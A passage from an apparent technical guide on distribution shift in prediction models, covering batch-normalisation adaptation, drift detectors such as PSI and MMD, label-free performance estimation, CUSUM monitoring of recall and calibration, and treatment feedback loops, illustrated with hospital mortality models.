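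Normalisation cannot fix the remaining decline, which has other causes. Doctors took fewer samples to test for bacteria in the first ten hours of a stay, and screening swabs for MRSA, a resistant bacterium, fell by 86% over the decade. The study's definition of sepsis depends on when staff order such samples and antibiotics. The average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission, so the outcome itself had changed.

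The models that used Dascena's inputs (six vital signs and age) were steadier. The neural network's AUROC fell from 0.723 to 0.707, and the logistic regression's fell from 0.687 to 0.640. A blood pressure reading means much the same in any record system, if someone has matched the field names.

### Updating the normalisation inside a neural network

Many neural networks also apply a z-transformation internally. A network computes its prediction in layers, and each layer transforms the numbers from the previous one. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from these intermediate numbers and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of cases. After training, developers normally freeze them at their averages over the training data.

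If the inputs shift, the frozen values no longer fit. Batch-normalisation adaptation replaces them with values from the new inputs and leaves the learned weights alone. It needs no outcomes and no retraining. The version by Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, works as follows:

1. Collect n new cases and pass them through the network.
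2. At each normalisation layer, calculate the mean and variance of the new cases.
3. Blend them with the old values: new mean = (N · old mean + n · mean of new cases) ÷ (N + n), and likewise for the variance.
4. Normalise with the blended values and make the predictions.

N is the weight given to the old values, measured in new cases. If N = 16 and there are 16 new cases (n = 16), the old and new values count equally. Setting N to 0 discards the old values, which amounts to separate scaling inside the network. Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 new cases.

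On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar faults, the method raised a standard network's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.6% when it used batches of 8 images, and to 50.7% when it used all the images with the same fault. Using all the images also reduced the network's error on the benchmark's own measure from 76.7 to 62.2. Using more than 32 to 64 images brought little further improvement.

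Like the change of laboratory units, these faults alter the measurement but not the subject, since a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog. When the researchers shuffled the faults so that each batch contained many kinds, the method barely reduced the error rate, from 61.1% to 60.9%, because a single mean cannot correct faults that shift the data in different directions. The method also did not help networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion images, and it made the largest one slightly worse.

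Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, tested a version without blending. Their data included records of clicks on online advertisements, which are closer to a bank's or hospital's tables than photographs are. Artificial faults in these records worsened both AUROC and the Brier score, but less with adaptation. In their image tests, about 100 cases per batch were enough.

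Adaptation did poorly on a more natural change, lowering accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% on a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The old means still described the new pictures well, so replacing them with estimates from one batch only added error.

Updating at every batch also makes each prediction depend on the other cases in the batch, so a patient's risk score could change because of who else arrived that morning. Nado and colleagues found that calculating the new values once, from the first batch after a shift, and then freezing them caused only a marginal loss.

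Very small batches cause trouble because their means are unreliable. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) examined this with Tent, a method that updates the normalisation and adjusts a few weights to make the network's predictions more confident. It reports that a network with batch normalisation did much worse with batches of fewer than 8 images, while networks that normalise each image separately were less sensitive to batch size.

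Changes in class shares are a more serious problem for hospitals. Suppose one of the intermediate numbers is 4 for emergency patients and 0 for elective ones. In a batch with 20% emergencies, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so an emergency patient gets a normalised value of 2.0. In a batch with 80% emergencies, the mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is still 1.6, so the same patient gets 0.5. The patient's danger signal is weaker because the batch contains more emergencies. This is the same problem as in the earlier age example, but it occurs inside the network.

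*Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) replaces the normalisation values from the current batch with a running average over many batches. This keeps the values steadier when class proportions keep changing, but the average will also follow a lasting change in case mix. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) handles batches that mix several kinds of data by dividing each batch into groups of similar cases and normalising each group separately.

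Recent evaluations mostly confirm the early pattern. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested 15 kinds of image fault at five strengths, or 75 conditions. Updating the normalisation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points on average, with a gain of 26 points for noise but under 5 for weather effects such as fog and snow. Adaptation made the network worse in 7 of the 75 conditions. These were mild changes, such as slightly brighter pictures, where the unchanged network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. For the mildest change in brightness, accuracy fell by 0.8 points, or 1.1 with Tent.

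Results were less consistent on medical images. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods for outlining organs and tumours in seven types of image. No approach was best in every test, and several methods did much worse when the hospitals or devices differed greatly. In such comparisons the patients usually change along with the scanner. For brain tumours, the test scans differed from the training scans in equipment, scanning protocol and population. A method that removes every difference may therefore remove some that matter.

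Results are worst for tables of records, the kind of data that most risk models use. In *AdapTable*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied six existing adaptation methods, including Tent, to a neural network. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of events and non-events classified correctly, for which chance is 50%. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the unadapted network scored 56.3% and the six methods scored between 50.0% and 56.6%. For hospital readmissions, none improved on the unadapted network's 61.1%. A random forest with no adaptation scored 85.2% on the intensive-care task, so the choice of model mattered far more than adaptation.

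Kim and colleagues blame changed outcome rates, among other causes. Their own method estimates the new outcome rate from the model's predictions and adjusts each predicted risk accordingly, without changing the inputs. On a set of home-equity credit records, this raised the network's balanced accuracy from 53.2% to 65.8%. CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, scored 65.4% without adaptation and 65.5% with it. In Munich, mortality stayed at about 1%, so such a method had no clear change in the outcome rate to correct.

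### When to normalise

Normalisation is appropriate when the measurement has changed, as with new units, a new laboratory machine, new field names or new diagnosis codes. The inputs should be left alone when the population has changed, as with older patients, more emergencies or poorer loan applicants.

An input's average can shift because the patients have changed or because the input is being recorded differently. Checking inputs whose recording is unlikely to change, such as age, helps distinguish the two. If C-reactive protein values jump tenfold on the day the laboratory changes its software while patients' ages stay the same, the software is almost certainly the cause. Monitoring can detect the jump, but someone who knows the laboratory has to confirm the cause.

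Where a conversion is known, the team running the model can apply it from the date of the change and keep the model's original scaling. If a new machine's readings differ by an unknown amount, the laboratory can measure the difference by running the same blood samples on both machines. If the old machine is gone, the team can compare similar patients before and after the change, such as people of the same age having the same planned operation. Scaling by the average of all patients is a last resort, because that average also depends on who is being treated.

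When the measurement and the population change together, normalisation should convert the measurement and preserve the remaining differences in the data. The model may still be wrong about the new patients, but its inputs will be correct.

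## Monitoring inputs and predictions before outcomes are known

A team can correct for a new laboratory unit or a changed case mix only after noticing it, and outcomes often arrive too late to help. If a model predicts death within 14 days, the hospital needs at least 14 days to learn whether today's predictions were right. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists similar delays in business. A bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and a subscription service learns that a customer has left only after the customer has been inactive for some time.

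Even outcomes that are known quickly accumulate slowly when events are rare, as with the Munich hospital's 11 deaths a month. Other outcomes stay unknown unless someone does extra work, as when radiologists reread X-rays to check an AI system's findings.

Inputs and predictions are available as soon as the model runs. Drift detectors compare a recent batch of this data with a reference batch from a period when the model worked well, and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than a set limit.

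### Testing one input at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which Kagerbauer and colleagues used on the Munich inputs, looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 48% of the old patients but only 40% of the new ones are aged 55 or younger, the gap at 55 is 8 percentage points. The test statistic is the largest gap at any age:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of patients with a value of z or less. At the 5% level, D is significant if it exceeds about 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two batches. This threshold is 8.6 percentage points with 500 patients in each batch and 3.0 with 4,000.

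The population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to monitor credit scores, measures the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. The analyst sorts the cases into categories or ranges and compares their shares:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share ÷ old share)

The table works this out for the types of admission that Andonov and colleagues reported in Munich.

| Admission | Before the pandemic | First wave | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
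|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elective | 72.6% | 66.8% | −0.058 | −0.083 | 0.005 |
| Emergency | 18.0% | 22.8% | 0.048 | 0.236 | 0.011 |
| Other | 9.4% | 10.4% | 0.010 | 0.101 | 0.001 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.017 |

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) gives 0.1 as the conventional cut-off, so a PSI of 0.017 would not raise an alarm. Emergencies would have had to reach about 31% of admissions to do so. The change was still not due to chance, which would produce a PSI of only about 0.001 with 2,251 new patients and a much larger reference group. A monitoring report should give both the size of a change and its p-value, because a small change can still be certain.

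Neither method can detect a change that affects only combinations of inputs. For example, if the age distribution of all patients and the share of emergencies stay the same, but emergency patients are now mostly elderly, both methods will miss the change.

### Testing all inputs at once

The classifier used in importance weighting to tell old cases from new ones can also detect a shift. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, train it on half of the old cases and half of the new ones, then test it on the rest. If both sets come from the same population, its accuracy stays near 50%. With 1,000 test cases, half of them new, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance.

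The classifier also shows which new cases least resemble the old ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label these cases and comparing the labels with the model's predictions, as a rough test of whether the shift is harmful. This works for a diagnosis that a doctor can make from the record, but not for whether a patient will die next week. The classifier can also succeed for trivial reasons. For example, a running invoice number lets it separate any two months perfectly, so the analyst should remove such inputs first.

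Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no classifier. It compares how similar cases are within each batch and between the batches:

MMD² = average similarity of two old cases + average similarity of two new cases − 2 · average similarity of an old and a new case

The similarity of two cases is e^(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between them and σ sets the scale. It is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. If the old and new batches come from the same population, cases are about as similar between batches as within them, and MMD² is about zero. To get a p-value, the analyst pools all the cases, splits them at random into two new batches, recalculates MMD², and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD² at least as large as that of the original batches.

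MMD becomes less sensitive as the number of inputs grows. Black-box shift detection avoids this by testing the model's predictions instead of its inputs. For the Munich models, it would test one predicted risk per patient instead of 2,775 inputs. Changes in inputs that the model ignores then don't affect the test. Rabanser and colleagues compared many ways of condensing the data, using collections of small photographs with artificial shifts, and found that testing the predictions of an existing classifier worked best overall.

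None of these detectors can find concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as when a vaccine lowers patients' risk but vaccination isn't included in their records.

### A detector for seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried this approach in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, using the records of 143,049 internal medicine patients from 2010 to August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks.

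To choose a detector, the researchers added random noise to the inputs or swapped features, then compared how well different combinations of methods detected the change. MMD on the model's predictions did best. Artificial shifts allow a fair comparison because the researchers know exactly what they changed, but a detector that is good at finding noise may be less good at finding a new kind of patient.

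Each day in the simulated deployment, the detector compared patients from the latest 14 days with the reference data. The researchers chose 14 days because the average stay was just under two weeks and a shorter window would contain too few patients.

The detector found no shift between men and women, but it found one for age groups under 65, and the shift was larger for younger patients. It also detected a shift for patients who came from nursing homes or acute care institutions. When a model trained at community hospitals was applied at academic hospitals, the detector found a shift, but it found none when a model trained at academic hospitals was applied at community hospitals.

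It also detected changes in how often one hospital tested for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. The changes happened in 2015 and 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. After both changes, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower. The reported margin of error comes from retraining the model five times, so, as in Munich, it doesn't account for random variation in which patients came.

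In February 2015, two hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a more sensitive one. The detector found no shift, probably because it examines only predictions and the new test changed few of them. The predictions may still have become less accurate, because a more sensitive test finds milder damage and the same result may have come to mean a lower risk.

The detector found no COVID-19 shift when the researchers pooled all the pandemic patients, but the rolling window showed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Dilution can explain the difference. If only April's patients were unusual and they made up a sixth of the pool, every difference in the pooled data would be a sixth as large as in April alone. PSI and MMD² grow roughly with the square of such differences, so they would shrink to about one thirty-sixth, while the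 number of patients would be only six times larger. The pool would therefore provide weaker evidence of a shift than April alone, which is why a short window can detect a sudden shift that a long one misses.

The team also used the alarms to trigger retraining, a separate question from whether the alarms were right.

### A detected shift with a steady AUROC

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital group near Toronto. Their model predicts 14 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. They applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to these predictions, to a compressed version of each image, and to both together.

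The combined detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's average AUROC barely changed. The delay arose partly because each comparison used 500 images from a 30-day period, and the researchers lengthened that period when too few patients came in, as happened at the start of the pandemic.

The steady AUROC does not prove that the model remained accurate, because it averages over 14 findings that do not include COVID-19. The outcome labels came from a separate program that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can make such labels unreliable too. In their artificial shifts, averages over all findings changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings changed more but were also noisier.

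The test's sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers added extra men to the recent batch, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 only once the added men made up 40% of the batch. The hospital group took about 130 usable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 took about a month. At the pace of the first wave, the Munich hospital would have needed three and a half months to operate on 4,000 patients.

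Sensitivity also depended on which group grew. The detector flagged a shift when patients aged 18–35 replaced 5% of the batch, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. The groups' initial sizes explain part of this difference. Young adults were 6% of all patients, so replacing 5% of the batch with more of them raised their share to 10.7%, a PSI of 0.03 for that group against everyone else. The same replacement with patients over 65 raised their share only from 62% to 63.9%, a PSI of 0.0015. But replacing 30% with older patients gives a PSI of 0.06, twice the PSI at which the detector flagged the increase in young adults, so X-rays of young adults presumably also look more distinctive. Group size can't fully explain the detector's sensitivity, because Kore and colleagues found that it was more sensitive to extra inpatients, who were 57% of the total, than to extra outpatients, who were 19%.

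Such a detector might quickly detect an increase in a hospital's young patients but take months to detect an increase in its older ones. For a model that predicts death, the increase in older patients is probably the more important one to detect.

Kore and colleagues also describe how drift detection can help when outcomes are available, by showing that the sample used to check a model no longer matches the patient population. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women because that was once the patient mix. The check shows an error rate of 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the check still shows 9.2% until somebody notices that the patients have changed.

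### Does an alarm predict harm?

Lee's study tested whether detectors can tell a harmful shift from a harmless one. It used eight tasks on business records, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping conditions. The study trained the models on orders placed before February 2020 and tested them on orders placed after July 2020.

The study measures reliability by conformal coverage. A conformal predictor gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The analyst uses cases with known answers to make the sets just large enough to include the true answer a chosen share of the time, here 90%. Coverage is the share of new cases in which the set includes the true answer.

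Lee adjusted the sets on orders from February to July 2020, so the losses in coverage arose between the early and the later pandemic. Coverage fell from 90.8% to 13.7% for payment terms, by 0.1 percentage points for the sales office, and by between 8.5 and 71.6 points for the other six tasks. In a comparison using only orders from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by no more than 2.0 points for any task.

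Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a classifier and the population stability index (PSI) all detected a shift on all eight tasks. However, the size of the shift hardly correlated with the loss of coverage, with a rank correlation (ρ) of at most 0.19.

This result is less decisive than it looks. Lee set the PSI cut-off at 0.002, a fiftieth of the conventional value, and with 89,000 or more test orders almost any difference would exceed it. With only eight tasks, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. Coverage also isn't the same as accuracy. On shipping conditions, accuracy rose by 11.9 points while coverage fell by 71.6.

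Five of the eight tasks concern whole orders, and Lee's table of input shifts gives all five the same average Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, 0.50. Yet their losses of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points. A detector that uses only inputs could not have told these tasks apart, because the inputs had shifted equally and the difference lay in how each model used them.

Lee therefore proposes checking, before deployment, how much a model depends on its most important input. Across the eight tasks, this dependence had a correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. Three of the four most dependent models lost more than 70 points. For at least two of those three, the most important input was a document number, and hardly any of its values occurred in both periods. The check worked for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, but not for random forests (correlation 0.30) or a neural network (0.43).

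In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) found a closer link between shift and performance. Using a Boston hospital's records for 2008–2019, they trained models to predict death, each on one year's data, and tested them on every other year. Mortality was stable over the period, but the input data fell into two groups, from before and after the change of disease codes. Models performed best on patients from the same side of the change as their training data.

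The paper's p-values, mostly 0.02 or 0.03, overstate this evidence because they were calculated as if the years could occur in any order. Both groupings split 12 years into an early and a late block, and two such splits placed at random would fall within a year of each other about one time in four. The dates are also uncertain by a year because the database obscures them. The change of codes is still a believable cause, given how much it harmed the sepsis model that Yang and colleagues rebuilt, but a single break isn't enough to establish that larger shifts do more harm.

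A drift alarm is therefore a reason to examine the model, but the size of the drift is a poor guide to urgency. Leest and colleagues likewise say that drift measures in industry correlate weakly with actual loss of performance.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods try to estimate the loss itself. The simplest assumes the model's probabilities are correct and uses them to calculate the expected precision and recall, as the model-based c-statistic does for AUROC.

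These estimates are only as good as the model's calibration, and neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this using old cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose a network's confidence averages 95% on old images, but only 88% of its answers are right. The analyst lowers the probabilities until they average 88%, then applies the same correction to new images. If the corrected probabilities for the new images average 80%, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

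Applying the same confidence correction to all classes works badly when some are rare, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each class, which also lets them estimate precision and recall. These measures matter in a hospital with 1% mortality, where a model that predicts survival for everyone is 99% accurate but misses every death. They report that their tool reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world image classification. Their tests concentrate on changes in how images are taken, so they provide less evidence about changes in who is ill.

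Confidence is also a poor guide to cases unlike any in the training data. In the three of Lee's tasks that lost more than 70 points of coverage, the models became more confident after the shift, even though their answer sets then missed the true answer in most cases. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) reports that confidence-based performance estimates work under mild shifts, and improves them by counting every input too far from the training data as an error.

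Importance weighting can also estimate the model's performance, by measuring it on the reweighted old cases. Like the confidence methods, it assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. Leest and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They estimated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

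| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When subscribers really did become less active, importance weighting was almost exactly right. In the second row, a fault in joining two data tables set activity to zero for half the subscribers, though most of them were still listening and had no plans to leave. Importance weighting gave extra weight to earlier subscribers with zero activity, who really had lost interest, so its estimate was worse than assuming no change.

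Optimal transport assumes the opposite, that the records have changed but the people have not, so it matches each new case to an old one and uses the old case's outcome. It did well after the data fault and badly after the change in behaviour. To use each method, the user must therefore already know what kind of shift has occurred.

When the fault is known, Leest and colleagues reproduce it on old data by blanking out the same share of activity records. They then weight the old subscribers by inputs the fault did not affect and score the model on the result. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair would improve the model's performance, which helps a team decide what to fix first. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) relaxes the usual assumption differently, by letting the outcome rate and a few inputs change together.

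No such method can detect a change in risk that does not change the inputs. In the earlier example, the risk for emergency patients fell, and a model predicted 125 deaths when 100 occurred. The model's probabilities and the weighted outcomes of earlier patients both give an estimate of 125.

### What to monitor, and how many false alarms to expect

The free Python library *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) maps how far apart batches of data are. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For the Munich admissions, the distance would be about 0.06. A separate part of the library trains and tests models on each batch, but it needs outcomes.

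Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform on past chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts, using two commercial AI products. For each finding, the platform adds up evidence, patient by patient, that a product has begun to report it more or less often than the patients' age and sex would suggest. The researchers set each alarm limit so that a stable product would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm during the study. Four alarms went off, but some may be due to chance, because the platform ran a separate chart for each finding, product and direction of change without correcting for the number of charts.

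The platform also flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual. Most had flaws, such as a badly positioned patient, but the limit was designed to flag somewhat under 10% of images whether or not anything had changed. At the other trust, the platform deleted its monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. A hospital that wants to investigate an alarm needs to keep the data for longer.

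For a risk model like Munich's, the most useful measure is probably the share of patients above the alarm threshold. The figures for Andonov and colleagues' model imply that this share rose from about 8% before the pandemic to 11% in the first wave. With 37 patients a day, the rise would have been about twice the standard error after one week and four times after four weeks. By then, the hospital would have had about 11 deaths. A rise in the share could mean that patients are sicker or that the model is wrong, but ward staff get more alarms in either case.

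The average prediction belongs next to it, followed by the ten or so inputs the model relies on most and the share of missing values in each. Age and type of admission are worth watching even if the model hardly uses them, because they help distinguish a change in patients from a change in how data are recorded.

Monitoring every input produces many false alarms. A team that tests 100 inputs every week at the 5% level should expect five false alarms a week, or 260 a year, even if nothing changes. If the inputs were independent, a week with no false alarm would occur about once every three years. Correlation between inputs doesn't change the average, but it makes false alarms occur together, so they look more like a real shift. Testing all 2,775 Munich inputs would give about 139 false alarms a week.

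The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 inputs, an input triggers an alarm only if its p-value is 0.0005 or lower, so false alarms occur in at most one week in 20, or two to three weeks a year. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. For 260 patients a week and a large reference batch, it raises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap needed for an alarm from 8.4 to 12.6 percentage points with 100 inputs, or to 10.7 with ten.

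All these figures assume that ordinary weeks differ only by chance, which isn't true of a hospital at Christmas or a shop before a holiday. It is safer to run the detector over two or three years of past data and count how often it would have raised an alarm. With overlapping windows, like the 14-day window in Toronto, one odd week can raise an alarm every day for a fortnight, and the team should count these as one. The team can then set the limit according to how many investigations the staff have time for. If they have time for two a year, the limit is the level that past data crossed about twice a year. The team also applies the cut-off for size, so that a busy service with thousands of cases a day does not investigate differences too small to matter.

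## Monitoring performance as outcomes arrive

Input detectors can show that something has changed, but checking whether the predictions are still right requires outcomes. The Munich hospital had about 11 deaths a month, so it would have needed a method that extracts as much information as possible from each death.

### What to track

For an alarm like Munich's, the team should count the deaths that the alarm caught and missed, which gives recall, and the true and false alarms, which gives precision. The team should also track the total number of alarms, which determines the workload and can be counted before outcomes arrive. The simplest check of calibration compares the number of deaths with the sum of the predicted risks. This check is rough over short periods, because if a month's predictions add up to 11 deaths, chance alone can easily produce anything from 5 to 18.

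Overall figures can hide a failure in one group. If planned operations account for a fifth of the deaths, and recall for those patients halves from 0.72 to 0.36, overall recall falls only to 0.65. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of surgical risk models from 2014 to 2023, notes that hospitals currently monitor and update models for the whole patient population. *KAISEN* (2026) instead monitors the gap in error rates between groups, but describes this as a first attempt, well short of a validated clinical tool.

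### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that the measure should rarely cross if nothing has changed. The classic version, the Shewhart chart, usually puts the limits three standard deviations from the baseline average. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), this corresponds to 99.73% confidence.

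Andonov and colleagues' model had a recall of 0.72 before the pandemic. With 11 deaths a month, the standard deviation of monthly recall is √(0.72 · 0.28 ÷ 11), or 0.135, so the chart's lower limit, three standard deviations below 0.72, is 0.31. The chart raises an alarm if the model predicts three or fewer of the 11 deaths. Even if recall has halved, the chance of an alarm in any one month is only about 40%.

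A Shewhart chart judges each month separately, so several poor months in a row may never trigger it. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence instead. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, give the standard formula:

U = max(0, previous U + X − μ₀ − K)

To monitor recall, let X be 1 for a missed death and 0 for a caught one. The normal miss rate, μ₀, is 0.28. K is half the increase the team wants to detect quickly. Here the team wants to detect a halving of recall, which would raise the miss rate from 0.28 to 0.64, so K is 0.18. Each missed death then adds 0.54 to the total and each caught death subtracts 0.46, but the total never goes below zero. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, H, which is 2 in this invented series.

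| Death | Result | Change | Total (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | −0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | Caught | −0.46 | 0.08 |
| 4 | Caught | −0.46 | 0 |
| 5 | Caught | −0.46 | 0 |
| 6 | Caught | −0.46 | 0 |
| 7 | Missed | +0.54 | 0.54 |
| 8 | Missed | +0.54 | 1.08 |
| 9 | Caught | −0.46 | 0.62 |
| 10 | Missed | +0.54 | 1.16 |
| 11 | Missed | +0.54 | 1.70 |
| 12 | Missed | +0.54 | 2.24 (alarm) |

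The single miss at the second death soon cancels out, but the run of misses from the seventh death on adds up until it triggers an alarm. The last zero before the alarm also shows roughly when the change happened.

H determines how often false alarms occur. With H = 2 and recall still at 0.72, this chart raises a false alarm after about 140 deaths on average, or roughly once every 13 months. If recall has halved, the chart detects the drop after about 10 deaths on average, or about a month. The Shewhart chart would take two or three months to detect the same drop, but would raise a false alarm only about once in 30 years.

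### How long detection takes

A standard sample-size formula shows how many deaths it takes to confirm a fall in recall from p₀ to p₁. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, it is approximately:

n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

About 10 deaths, or one month in Munich, are enough to confirm a drop by half, from 0.72 to 0.36, but confirming a drop to 0.60 takes about 92 deaths, or more than eight months. With the 22 deaths of the first wave, the hospital could have reliably detected only a drop to about 0.47 or below.

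The CUSUM chart detects a fall in recall to 0.60 after 38 deaths on average, but it is faster than the test only because it allows more false alarms. When recall has not changed, the chart has nearly a 50% chance of raising an alarm over 92 deaths, compared with 5% for the test.

Precision is no quicker to check, even though alarms outnumber deaths by about eight to one. At the pre-pandemic alarm rate, Munich would have had about 90 alarms a month, with 9% of them followed by a death. Because that share is so small, confirming that it had halved would take about 206 alarms, or more than two months.

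For rare outcomes, monitoring can reveal a collapse in performance within weeks but takes most of a year to confirm a moderate decline. Confirming a decline in a subgroup takes longer. If a fifth of the deaths follow planned operations, confirming a fall to 0.60 for those patients takes three and a half years. Ten similar hospitals using the same model could pool their deaths and confirm the overall fall within a month, provided that the shift affected them all. A hospital could also track a more common outcome, such as unplanned transfer to intensive care, if the model's scores also predict it.

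A very busy service collects so many outcomes that even small changes in performance can be statistically significant. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) warn in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that such changes can trigger clinically unnecessary updates. A monitoring plan should therefore state the smallest fall in performance that would matter and how long it would take to detect.

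### Tracking calibration continuously

Franck and colleagues adapted the CUSUM chart to calibration. Each patient's score compares how likely the outcome is if the model is right with how likely it is if the true odds are, say, twice what the model predicts. For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, doubling the odds gives a risk of 18.2%. The running total of scores rises by ln(18.2 ÷ 10), or 0.60, if the patient dies and falls by 0.10 if the patient survives. A death at a predicted risk of 50% adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising.

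This makes the chart well suited to sudden changes in case mix. If sicker patients arrive and the model rates their risk correctly, the extra deaths do not push the total up in the long run. The software also resets the alarm limit at each step, using outcomes simulated from the model's predictions, to keep the chance of a false alarm constant.

In Franck and colleagues' simulations, the charts raised a false alarm after 205 to 234 time points on average. When the true odds were double the predicted odds and outcomes arrived one at a time, the alarm came after 37 outcomes on average. But the simulations used predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half the cases had the event. With 1% mortality, collecting the same amount of evidence would take at least ten times as many patients.

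The team also has to decide in advance what kind of error to look for. Franck and colleagues use separate charts for predicted risks that are too low, too high, too extreme or not extreme enough. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, instead adjust a calibration curve slightly after each new outcome. They then track the size of the calibration error over an adaptive window, which grows while the error is steady. When the newest cases have a clearly larger error than the older ones, the method raises an alarm and drops the older cases.

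The cases left in the window probably come from after the change, which makes them candidates for updating the model. In simulations, the windows consisted mainly of cases from after the change. Davis and colleagues designed the method for models built with any learning algorithm, although Franck and colleagues describe it as limited to logistic regression.

A fixed-size window is simpler but mixes patients from before and after a change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients in New York that check calibration on a window of the latest 2,000 patients, which moves forward 500 patients at a time. If a sudden change happens at the start of a step, only a quarter of the patients in the next check arrived after the change, and it takes four steps for the window to contain only such patients.

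### When treatment changes the record

All these methods assume that the recorded outcome shows whether the prediction was right. That assumption fails when staff act on the predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not fall, so the prediction looks like a false alarm.

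Suppose that 100 patients would die without extra care, and that a model raises 800 alarms, 72 of them for these patients. Staff respond and save 36 of the 72. The records then show 64 deaths, of which the model flagged 36 and missed 28. Measured recall falls from 72% to 56% and measured precision from 9% to 4.5%, though the model predicts as well as before. A team that looked only at these metrics might switch off a model that was helping staff save patients.

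A model can also look accurate because doctors act on its predictions. If they give less treatment to patients with a low predicted chance of survival, more of those patients die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still have a good AUROC. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is not useful for treatment decisions, because decisions that improved survival would make the predicted risk of death too high.

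One solution is to withhold the scores for randomly chosen patients and measure performance on them. This gives a clean comparison, but it may be unethical once staff rely on the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose estimating how many events the model's alarms prevented and adding them back. In the example, adding back 36 deaths gives a recall of 72% (1 − 28/100) and a precision of 9% (72/800).

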